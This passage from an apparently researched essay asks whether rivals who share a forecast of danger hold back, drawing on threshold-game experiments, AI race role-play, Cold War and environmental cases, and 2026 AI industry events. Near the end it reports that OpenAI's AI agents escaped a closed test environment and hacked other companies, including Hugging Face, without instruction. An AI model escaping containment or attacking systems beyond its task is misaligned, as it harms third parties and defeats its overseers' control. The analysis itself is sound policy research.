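The students' incentives explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and everyone plans to buy 15 chips, a student who buys one fewer saves €1 but loses €15 in the disaster that follows. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and everyone plans to buy 20 chips, buying one fewer still saves €1 but raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The student loses 15 cents on average from the added risk, plus the 5 cents the chip would have earned. Each student therefore does better by cutting back, although each would finish with €30 if everyone bought 20 chips and with only €16 if nobody bought any.

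Pledges also became less reliable. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and only two groups failed, each because one member bought far fewer. When only the threshold was uncertain, students proposed higher targets, averaging 166 chips, but 82 per cent of them bought fewer chips than they had pledged. They said in a questionnaire that they had meant their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

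All the members of a group had the same forecast of the threshold, but it was too vague to keep them cooperating. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, because the average loss was still €15. Governments might therefore not need to agree exactly how bad a loss of control would be, but they might need a fairly precise idea of which AI systems would cause it. The experiment left out the most basic dispute about AI, which is whether there is a threshold at all. Even in the most uncertain groups, members knew that they would each lose at least €10 if the group bought fewer than 100 chips.

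A known threshold does not guarantee success either. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes an earlier game in which six players with €40 each had ten rounds to collect €120. Only about half of the groups succeeded, even though players in groups that failed faced a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever they had kept. Those players could not exchange proposals or pledges, and they had to give up half of their money, while Barrett and Dannenberg's students needed to spend only €6 each.

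### How precise a forecast must be

Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), tested how far uncertainty must shrink before cooperation returns. It used the same game with ranges of different widths around 150. If the range is *R* chips wide, a student who buys one chip fewer saves 95 cents (the €1 price minus the 5 cents the chip would have earned) but raises the chance of disaster by 1/*R*, which costs that student 15/*R* euros on average. Full cooperation can last only if 15/*R* is at least 0.95, so *R* can be no more than 15.8.

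| Threshold | Groups that avoided disaster | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the other six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None, though one had a 7% chance | 18% |

(The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably describe the same groups.)

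Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not save any groups, but narrowing it to 10 made a large difference. Steadily improving forecasts of AI danger might therefore seem to have no effect on cooperation until quite late. The formula also suggests that a larger loss would make up for a vaguer forecast. If the loss were €95 instead of €15, cooperation could in theory survive a range of 100 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test losses that large, but if the formula holds, governments might manage with only a rough idea of where the danger began, provided they agreed that losing control of AI would be vastly worse than restraint.

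In practice, forecasts would improve after governments had begun to act. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) studied this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If a group's total fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

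| Information about the threshold | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | 40% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | 70% |

The narrow warning clearly increased contributions in the second half of the game. The success rate also rose from 30 to 70 per cent, but with only ten groups in each version, that rise could be due to chance.

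The warnings in that experiment made the threshold clearer without changing its expected value. A warning about AI might instead reveal that the danger was closer than people had thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this kind of warning in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 people in groups of five. The groups that would receive a warning at first expected a threshold of about 100 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was about 150. Players then contributed much more, but only 28 per cent of groups reached 150 after a vague warning and 36 per cent after a precise one. Among groups that had faced an uncertain threshold averaging 150 from the beginning, 28 per cent reached it.

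Groups had little time to catch up. A group that had contributed 60 tokens by half-time needed another 90 and could add at most 100. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model of AI companies, firms that race too far past the safe level can lose their reason to slow down. Knowing the higher threshold of 150 exactly from the start helped more, but precise information did less for cooperation when groups had to contribute more. Only 64 per cent of groups reached the known threshold of 150, whereas every group reached a known threshold of 100.

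In all these games, generous players can make up for selfish ones. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* compares these games with a "weakest link" game, where others cannot make up for one player's low contributions. Uncertainty about the threshold did not affect contributions when they were added together, which conflicts with Barrett and Dannenberg's result. Uncertainty was much more harmful in the weakest-link game, although non-binding pledges helped there too. Releasing a dangerous AI model resembles the weakest-link game, because one company's caution cannot undo another's release.

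### When players have different information

Cooperation is harder to study when players hold conflicting evidence, but the situation is also closer to the dispute over AI. Cox and Stoddard (2018), in *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, had groups of three play ten rounds, and in each round every player had one token to keep or contribute. A contributed token gave each member either 1.1 tokens or nothing, with equal probability. Each player received a private hint about which it would be, and the hint was right 80 per cent of the time. The three hints would therefore conflict in nearly half of all rounds.

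In some groups, players could then send each other the message "High" or "Low", whether or not it was true. Most messages were truthful, and players relied on them. A selfish player, however, should always say "High" to encourage the others to contribute, and if everyone did this the messages would be worthless. Many players contributed when at least two of the three pieces of information were favourable, even if the unfavourable one was their own hint. This rule was sensible as long as people told the truth, since the majority of three such hints is right about 90 per cent of the time.

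Cox and Stoddard then gave players more reason to lie. In one version the hints were less accurate, and in another, contributions benefited the other players even in the bad case. Players lied more often in both, and communication helped less. Rivals with conflicting forecasts of AI might therefore learn from each other if they had little to gain from lying. A government that wanted to race ahead while its rival slowed down would have much more to gain from exaggerating the danger.

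People can also coordinate better when they see that others are trying to learn the facts. *You Know, So I Know!* (Stangenberg and Xu, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of players each had 10 units of money and could contribute 0, 5 or 10. If their total contribution reached a threshold, which was equally likely to be 10 or 20, each received a bonus of 15. Pairs succeeded 27 per cent of the time without further information. The rate rose to 39 per cent when players could privately buy a hint that was 90 per cent accurate, and to 50 per cent when each player could see whether the other had bought a hint, though not what it said.

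When both players bought hints, they succeeded 54 per cent of the time if the purchases were private and 69 per cent if they were visible. Players tended to contribute more when they saw that their partner had bought hints, and less when they saw that their partner had chosen not to. Two governments might similarly gain from showing each other that they are seriously studying the danger of AI, even if they keep their findings secret. But both players in this game wanted to reach the threshold, whereas a government hoping to win a race might use its research to go faster.

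Evidence on common knowledge supports the same conclusion. In *Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game* (2022), Deutchman, Amir and colleagues ran two preregistered studies with 4,111 participants, varying what players knew about their group members' knowledge of the threshold. They concluded that common knowledge increased cooperation by making players less uncertain about what the others would do. *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014) likewise found that people treat common knowledge as grounds for coordinating for mutual gain. According to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*, that work involved 1,033 people, and the researchers created common knowledge by broadcasting information over a loudspeaker. These experiments support stating a forecast publicly and jointly rather than in private briefings, at least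 where the parties already prefer joint restraint.

A group may also refuse to learn the facts. *When Collective Ignorance is Bliss* (Ginzburg and Guerra, 2017) studied committees deciding on a reform that would help some members and hurt others, depending on the facts. The committee could vote to learn the facts for free. In theory, it votes to stay ignorant when the members whose choice depends on the facts are more divided than those whose minds are made up, and a laboratory experiment supported this. Countries that expect advanced AI to affect them very differently might therefore resist even a free and accurate joint assessment.

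None of these experiments measured support for restraint after people learned that a rival feared the same disaster. The closest is *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, in which players answered yes-or-no questions about the group's prospects and whether others should do more. Even this simple communication made groups more willing to act. The most generous players tended to be hopeful about reaching the target but unhappy with progress so far, while free riders quickly lost hope. The messages were mainly about whether the group would succeed, so the study provides little evidence about how American officials would react to learning that Chinese officials feared losing control of AI.

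### Racing in the laboratory

Direct experiments on AI races are rare. According to a project description from Teesside University, researchers had used paid experiments to study climate risk but never AI risk. Fernández Domingos and Han have since run such an experiment on AI races, but still describe the evidence as limited. Their 338 participants raced in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which was more likely the more often they had chosen the unsafe option.

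Neither the size of the risk nor players' general attitudes to risk had a significant effect on their choices. In the fullest statistical models, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option next. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later. If AI developers behaved like this, seeing a rival slow down might restrain them more than accepting a higher estimate of the danger. However, these patterns come only from the exploratory analyses.

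None of these experiments tests the unilateralist's curse. A test would need a group of people who want the same outcome, receive different estimates of an action's value and can each carry it out alone. The nearest case is the two students who each made their group fail in Barrett and Dannenberg's game with a known threshold, but they may have acted out of self-interest rather than misjudged the common good.

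### Intelligence Rising

Role-play gives players far more freedom than a laboratory game. In *Intelligence Rising*, they act as governments and AI companies over several years of imagined progress. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, although some conference games had up to 60. At least 39 of the games included AI experts. The groups came from AI companies, think tanks, insurers, universities and elsewhere.

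The players form four teams, typically the United States, China and two technology companies. In each turn, teams negotiate and then choose their actions without knowing what the others have chosen. They can take two policy actions of their own invention, such as signing a treaty, poaching researchers or launching a cyberattack. They also assign resources to AI research, following a "technology tree" that sets out which advances must come before others. Teams can keep actions secret. A facilitator decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and military, cyber and diplomatic strength. Teams that reach the top of the tree build "radically transformative AI", with effects comparable to those of farming or the steam engine, and a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

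Companies usually raced each other and often neglected safety while telling governments that it mattered. Espionage was widespread, and the theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same turn, so there was no single winner. Players tended to split into American and Chinese blocs, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system.

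Agreements on safety usually came when governments imposed them, by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Rivals often began negotiating only near the end of the game, and under that pressure they usually failed to find terms that suited both countries. When they did reach a hasty deal, one side often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or fighting. A company might sign a treaty to stop advancing AI until safety research caught up, then continue in secret. The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and agreed on strict verification. However, governments that took strong steps on safety early could later move on to other goals.

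Many of these players probably believed AI was dangerous before they played. Most came through networks of people interested in AI risk, and the conference games all took place within the effective altruism movement, where that concern is common. If so, a widely held forecast of danger did not prevent racing. But the players were acting as presidents and chief executives, and some may have raced because they thought those people would.

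The game's rules also helped to produce these results. Its designers made companies outpace governments unless governments acted early, which partly explains why governments were slow to respond. The rules also make the game more dangerous when several teams build the most advanced AI, because each team rolls the dice separately and a single unsafe system can spoil the outcome. If three teams each had an 80 per cent chance of success, for example, all three would succeed only about half the time. Someone who expected AI to resemble an ordinary technology would have designed a different tree and might have seen much less conflict.

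The evidence comes from the memories of three facilitators, who also helped to design the game and write the paper. They had filled in reports on only 17 of the 43 games, and they regularly discussed their experiences with one another. Their accounts can reveal moves that a formal model leaves out, but they cannot show how often real governments would make them. By contrast, Barrett and Dannenberg could change one feature of a laboratory game and measure its effect, but their students had no voters, armies or secret laboratories, and could lose at most a few euros.

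There is some evidence that role-play can predict behaviour. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020), an account of the game's early versions, cites research comparing ways to forecast decisions in real conflicts. Experts and novices both did badly when they only imagined themselves in another person's position, but groups that acted out the roles with one another were much more accurate. The researchers could check these forecasts against what happened, which is not yet possible for a race to superintelligence.

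Avin and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people given the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they were told to play. Officials in Washington and Beijing could likewise draw different conclusions from the same report on AI just because one side reads it as the leader and the other as the challenger. One early game ended with a similar disagreement, in an imagined 2035 where somebody had built AGI and informed sources put the chance that it was safe at anything from 25 to 75 per cent.

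## Historical cases: rivals with and without a common forecast

Real governments have also had to act on forecasts of a new danger, and in some cases the outcome is now known. The cases below are a deliberate selection of famous, well-documented ones that differ in how far rivals shared a forecast. Dangers that rivals quietly agreed to ignore leave few records, so nobody can use cases like these to calculate how often a shared forecast prevents a race or an attack.

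### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In July 1955, American officials at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bisons, the Soviet Union's new long-range bombers. US Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of American estimates of Soviet forces, the Soviets had apparently flown the same ten aircraft past the stand in different formations. The push for more American bombers intensified after the show, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012).

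In 1956 American intelligence agencies jointly forecast that within four or five years the Soviet Union would have as many as 500 bombers able to reach the United States. The Soviets eventually built fewer than 100 Bison long-range bombers and kept about 100 of another model, the Bear, in service. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the period, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the error partly to an assumption about Soviet aims. American studies had found that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to destroy the targets they supposedly wanted to hit, so analysts readily believed evidence that pointed to that number.

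CIA economists found the mistake by studying the numbers painted on the bombers' tails. These ran from 10 to 14, then from 20 to 24, and so on, which suggested that the factory built bombers in batches of five. The Air Force had assumed batches of ten. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* records that the forecast of heavy bombers and tankers for 1959 fell from 250–450 in the 1957 estimate to 100–150 a year later.

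The belief about Soviet aims persisted after the correction. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. According to a new estimate that November, the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962. Kaplan writes that Air Force intelligence had essentially replaced bombers with missiles in its estimate and kept the same number. The table compares a more cautious forecast from February 1960 with what the Soviets actually had, using figures from a CIA history in Bird and Bird.

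| Date | Actual launchers | Launchers forecast by most agencies | Launchers forecast by the Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The main forecast for mid-1961 was therefore 35 to 50 times too high. CIA analysts had noticed that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and they found no sign of them. The Air Force replied that the United States had not looked in the right places. Spy planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union, so neither side could prove its case. The Air Force would also get more money if the Soviet missile force was large. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest forecasts.

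Satellites largely settled the argument. The first fully successful mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 spy-plane flights. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September 1961, the agencies put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers and expected 75 to 125 by mid-1963, a range that included the true number, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961). Most agencies had changed their estimates substantially, but the new evidence had less effect on the Air Force, which had the most to lose. It still believed in about 50 launchers in 1961, partly because it thought the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy implied a large force.

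Meanwhile, the United States had begun or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes after the Soviet successes of 1957. Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* says that the supposed missile gap also contributed to the deployment of American missiles in Europe. The false forecasts were only part of the cause. CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) also cites the shock of real Soviet achievements and public comparisons with American plans. The build-up continued after the forecasts were corrected, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

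Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, recalled in a WGBH interview that officials realised in early 1961 that the missile gap favoured the United States. He said so publicly that October. Both governments then roughly agreed on who was ahead, but this did not calm them. A year later, Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for the Soviet shortage of ICBMs.

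### Whether to attack China's nuclear programme

In the early 1960s, American officials disagreed about how dangerous a Chinese atomic bomb would be. President Kennedy feared that it would upset world politics to an "intolerable" degree, and he wanted the United States to be ready to act. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show how seriously his government considered an attack. In April 1963 the military chiefs listed options that included sabotage, a blockade, air raids and a single nuclear strike. They thought it unrealistic for the United States to use open force alone, but more promising if the Soviet Union cooperated.

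Kennedy therefore tried to persuade the Soviets to share his alarm. In July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman raised the subject in Moscow. Khrushchev answered that having the bomb would make China more restrained. He may have been more worried than he admitted, but he could hardly join the United States against another communist state.

Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, had also concluded that China would remain cautious, because its small arsenal would be vulnerable to a far larger American one and it would want the bomb mainly to deter an attack on its own territory. In April 1964 he added that a strike would probably delay the programme by only four or five years, might miss undiscovered facilities, and could provoke retaliation against Taiwan or American bases. Robert Komer, a White House official, saw that this forecast weakened the case for an attack. His superior, McGeorge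 Bundy, was still attracted to using force and complained that a summary of Johnson's work "defused the issue too much".

On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation against an unprovoked, unilateral attack on China's nuclear facilities. They left open joint action with the Soviet Union, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador again showed no interest. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

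American intelligence had misunderstood the Chinese nuclear programme that officials were considering attacking. In August 1964, analysts expected no test before the end of the year because they thought the bomb would need plutonium and China had too little. The bomb instead used uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that analysts believed was behind schedule. They had also mistaken a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. Commandos from Taiwan might have destroyed Baotou, one of the targets under discussion, without stopping the test. Models of preventive attack predict such mistakes when a state has imperfect information about its rival's progress.

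Burr and Richelson conclude that Robert Johnson's forecast proved far more accurate than Kennedy's. Its influence on the decision is less clear. Kennedy probably never saw the study. President Johnson received summaries, but he also faced an election and wanted to avoid war with China over Vietnam. Soviet reluctance was another of the main obstacles to an attack. If Khrushchev had shared Kennedy's forecast of danger and acted on it, the two powers might have attacked together.

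### Iraq in 2003

Forty years later, an American government acted on the more alarming forecast. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of them also judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. Several other governments, including some that opposed a war, also suspected that Iraq had kept some banned weapons.

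United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq that November. They visited hundreds of sites and found no stockpiles, and in March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no evidence that the nuclear programme had restarted. The United States and Britain invaded later that month. American investigators then found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not revived its nuclear programme. The invasion and the conflict that followed killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

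The wide agreement about Iraq's weapons was weaker evidence than it looked, because agencies relied on some of the same sources. One was an Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. The American government did not change its mind when searches found no weapons, because officials who expected Iraq to hide them could explain every empty site as successful concealment. The Air Force had explained missing Soviet missiles in much the same way, but in 1961 photographs covered enough of the Soviet Union to make that explanation hard to believe.

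France and Germany shared some of the suspicion and still preferred to let the inspections continue, so the estimate alone cannot explain the invasion. Some American officials had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for years. A more cautious estimate might not have stopped them, but it would have made the war much harder to justify to Congress, the public and allies.

### Nuclear winter

In the 1980s, scientists on both sides of the Cold War forecast a disaster that neither side could escape. Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested in 1982 that smoke from burning cities and forests could block sunlight after a nuclear war. The next year, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that a war involving several thousand megatons of explosives could lower temperatures on land to between −15 and −25°C. If they were right, a country that destroyed its enemy in a surprise attack might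 starve even if the enemy never fired back.

Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, two scientists in Moscow, also found severe cooling. American and Soviet researchers discussed the results publicly by satellite link in 1983, which was unusually open contact between the two sides. But the Soviet work relied on an adapted American climate model and American estimates of smoke, so the two groups agreed partly because they shared assumptions.

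By 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider in the United States had used a more detailed model and found milder cooling, which some people called "nuclear autumn". They still expected serious damage to agriculture. More recent models have again produced long and severe cooling, though scientists dispute how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere.

It is hard to tell whether the forecast changed what governments did. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, said in 2000 that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. The world's nuclear stockpile peaked around 1986, and in 1987 the superpowers signed a treaty banning a class of missiles. But Gorbachev also wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West, and a politician's recollection many years later is weak evidence of his motives.

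The American government drew a different conclusion from the same research. In 1985 the Defense Department told Congress that the possibility of nuclear winter strengthened the case for its existing policies, including deterrence and missile defence. Accepting that a war would be worse for everyone gave both governments a stronger reason to avoid one, but it did not settle whether they should disarm or make their threats more credible.

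### Ozone and climate

Governments have cooperated most successfully on protecting the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone. In 1978 the United States banned most sprays that contained CFCs, without waiting for a treaty. Major European producers resisted stronger controls. Some Europeans suspected that American companies had substitutes ready and were using the scare to gain an advantage.

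Scientists from many countries wrote joint international assessments of the evidence on ozone loss. In 1985, British researchers reported a large, unexpected loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, before scientists had established the cause, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Measurements soon confirmed that chlorine from CFCs was responsible, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals.

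Official estimates at the time put the treaty's costs to the United States in the tens of billions of dollars and its benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths, in the trillions. By those figures, the cuts would have been worthwhile even if no other country had joined. A few companies made most CFCs, and they could hope to sell the substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

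Climate scientists have built a more elaborate system for reaching agreement. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988, assesses thousands of studies, and its member governments approve the main summaries line by line. Each government therefore knows which findings the others have accepted, which is close to the common knowledge that a shared forecast requires. But annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990.

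The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for industrial countries but not for developing ones. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. Emissions might have risen further without the assessments, which helped justify support for solar power and other alternatives. Still, governments have accepted the forecast much more readily than the sacrifices it seems to require.

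### Experts or interests?

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on international cooperation, Haas (1992) offers one explanation of how shared forecasts can work. When a problem is technical and uncertain, leaders may not know what outcome would be best for their country. Haas argues that networks of recognised experts, which he calls "epistemic communities", can help them work this out by explaining causes and effects, proposing policies and identifying what to negotiate about. If members of the same network advise several governments, those governments may come to define their interests in compatible ways.

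The ozone case fits this account fairly well. Atmospheric scientists identified a danger nobody could see, and officials in several countries relied on the same research. Kennedy had no comparable group to bring Moscow and Washington together over China. Robert Johnson coordinated his study with officials from several American agencies, but that is closer to a common forecast within one government than to one between rivals.

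The main objection is that governments' interests explain the outcomes better. The political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta argued in 1994 that governments support environmental treaties most strongly when their countries are vulnerable to the damage and can reduce it cheaply. On this view, climate experts described the problem about as well as ozone experts did, but asked governments to give up something much more valuable. The fuels that cause most warming supply most of the world's energy, while the benefits of reducing their use are spread across every country and many generations.

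The two explanations overlap, because a government can't know that it has an interest in protecting ozone until somebody discovers the danger. Science also changed the interests of CFC producers by making regulation more likely and substitutes more profitable. But comparing ozone with climate suggests that expert agreement helps most when it shows that restraint costs little compared with the harm, and helps much less when restraint is expensive and each country would like others to pay for it.

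Studies of successful expert groups may also exaggerate the groups' influence. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that most of this research has focused narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases. Researchers who study one treaty in depth can find experts involved at every stage and still not know whether the treaty would have happened without them.

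### What separated the cases

| Case | Did the rivals share a forecast? | What could test it? | What did restraint cost? | What followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | No, because Soviet leaders were bluffing | Satellite photographs | Risk of falling behind | American build-up |
| China's bomb | No, and American officials disagreed | China's later behaviour | Accepting another nuclear power | No attack |
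| Iraq | Several governments suspected hidden weapons | Inspections, which Washington discounted | Leaving an enemy in power | Invasion |
| Nuclear winter | Scientists did in part, leaders less clearly | Mainly computer models | Giving up weapons | Arms cuts, for disputed reasons |
| Ozone | Increasingly | Measurements of the atmosphere | Little, once substitutes existed | Strong treaty |
| Climate | Yes, to a large extent | Measurements and models | Changing the energy supply | Weak limits |

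Agreement on a forecast was not closely associated with restraint in these cases. Governments agreed more formally about climate than about anything else in the table but took weak action, while the United States refrained from attacking China without any agreement with Moscow. Ozone and climate differed more clearly in how expensive it was to act than in the quality of the science. The downsides of acting also help to explain the decision about China, since Robert Johnson's studies made an attack look harmful to the United States as well as unnecessary.

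Verification helped most when rivals disagreed about something they could count. Satellites could find missile launchers, but they could not show whether Mao Zedong would behave cautiously once he had a bomb. Trust in a forecast's source also mattered. Khrushchev had no reason to accept an American forecast about China that was also an invitation to attack it, whereas the ozone assessments gave suspicious governments research that their own scientists had helped produce. There are too few cases, and they differ in too many ways, to say how much each of these conditions contributed.

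AI lacks several features that made the ozone treaty possible. CFC producers could sell a substitute that did nearly the same job, but a company that gives up a more powerful AI model may have nothing equally valuable to sell. The gains from racing also go largely to the leading companies and countries, while everyone would share the harm from a loss of control. AI resembles climate change in that respect, but a country that holds back on AI may fear military defeat as well as higher costs.

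The evidence about loss of control is closer to the evidence for nuclear winter. Researchers can test parts of the argument, but they cannot observe the full disaster and still prevent it. Satellite photographs would also resolve less disagreement about AI than they did about missiles, because the important work happens inside data centres. There is also less time. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, while AI developers now release important new models within weeks of each other. Several groups have proposed an AI counterpart to the climate panel. It would have to work much faster than the original, and governments could accept its findings and still decide that restraint would mean giving up too much.

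## What AI companies and their staff have done while disagreeing

The heads of several AI companies have warned for years that the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe. In 2026 they began to call for slower development together, and two of the companies delayed parts of their own work. This is the closest thing to a real test of whether rivals who agree about a danger hold back, though much else changed in the same months.

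### New laboratories and an ignored letter

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then a leading laboratory, the year before. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Amodei later explained that leaving with people he trusted had seemed more productive than arguing with someone else's vision. In November 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, voted to remove Altman as chief executive, but changed his mind within days. He left in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence.

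These founders largely agreed that advanced AI could be dangerous but disagreed about who should build it, and each disagreement led to another competitor. Ambition and money may have mattered too, but the pattern fits Tan's account of founders who trust only themselves with AI.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defends the decision to start Anthropic. Amodei argues that a careful company can reduce the danger from the whole industry, because other companies copy its safety research and compete for the same staff. He says that when recruits turn down other companies and cite a particular Anthropic safety practice as the reason, those companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. He concedes that a leading company also speeds up the field. It is hard to know which effect has been larger, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without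 Anthropic.

No leading laboratory paused in response to the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023. Musk signed it and announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach safety researchers much. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. For this reason, someone could accept the letter's forecast of danger and still reject the pause it proposed.

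Experts agreed more readily on pausing at some later point. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the same year, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The question did not define "sufficiently", so people with very different forecasts could say yes.

Companies later wrote similar conditions into their own safety policies. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds firm commitments to stop work or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But each company sets its own thresholds. Anthropic has noted that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them, so a careless rival could weaken another company's commitment.

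### The employees' letter

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the agents were running with reduced safeguards for a cybersecurity test, but that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

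A week after that disclosure, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a senior executive at Google DeepMind. Early versions listed 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324, including Sutskever.

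The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for a slowdown "if it ever becomes necessary". OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). People could therefore support the letter whether they thought a slowdown was already needed or would not be needed for a decade.

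John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter because he thought it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that no one was willing to stop alone. The letter mentions intense competitive pressure on companies and countries not to slow down unilaterally. It did not immediately lead to restraint, joint or unilateral, but it made it much harder for any of these companies to assume that its rivals' staff were unworried.

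### OpenAI slows down alone

OpenAI did slow down soon afterwards, because of more immediate concerns about cyber risk. In early August it announced that it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities, and it held back work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra had led to its new safeguards. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that the company was also pausing some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks.

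Further tests confirmed the suspicion. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated Astra as its first "Critical" model for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's response was to prepare a release with stronger safeguards. By mid-November the research group Epoch AI was already comparing a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Anthropic's best public model in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

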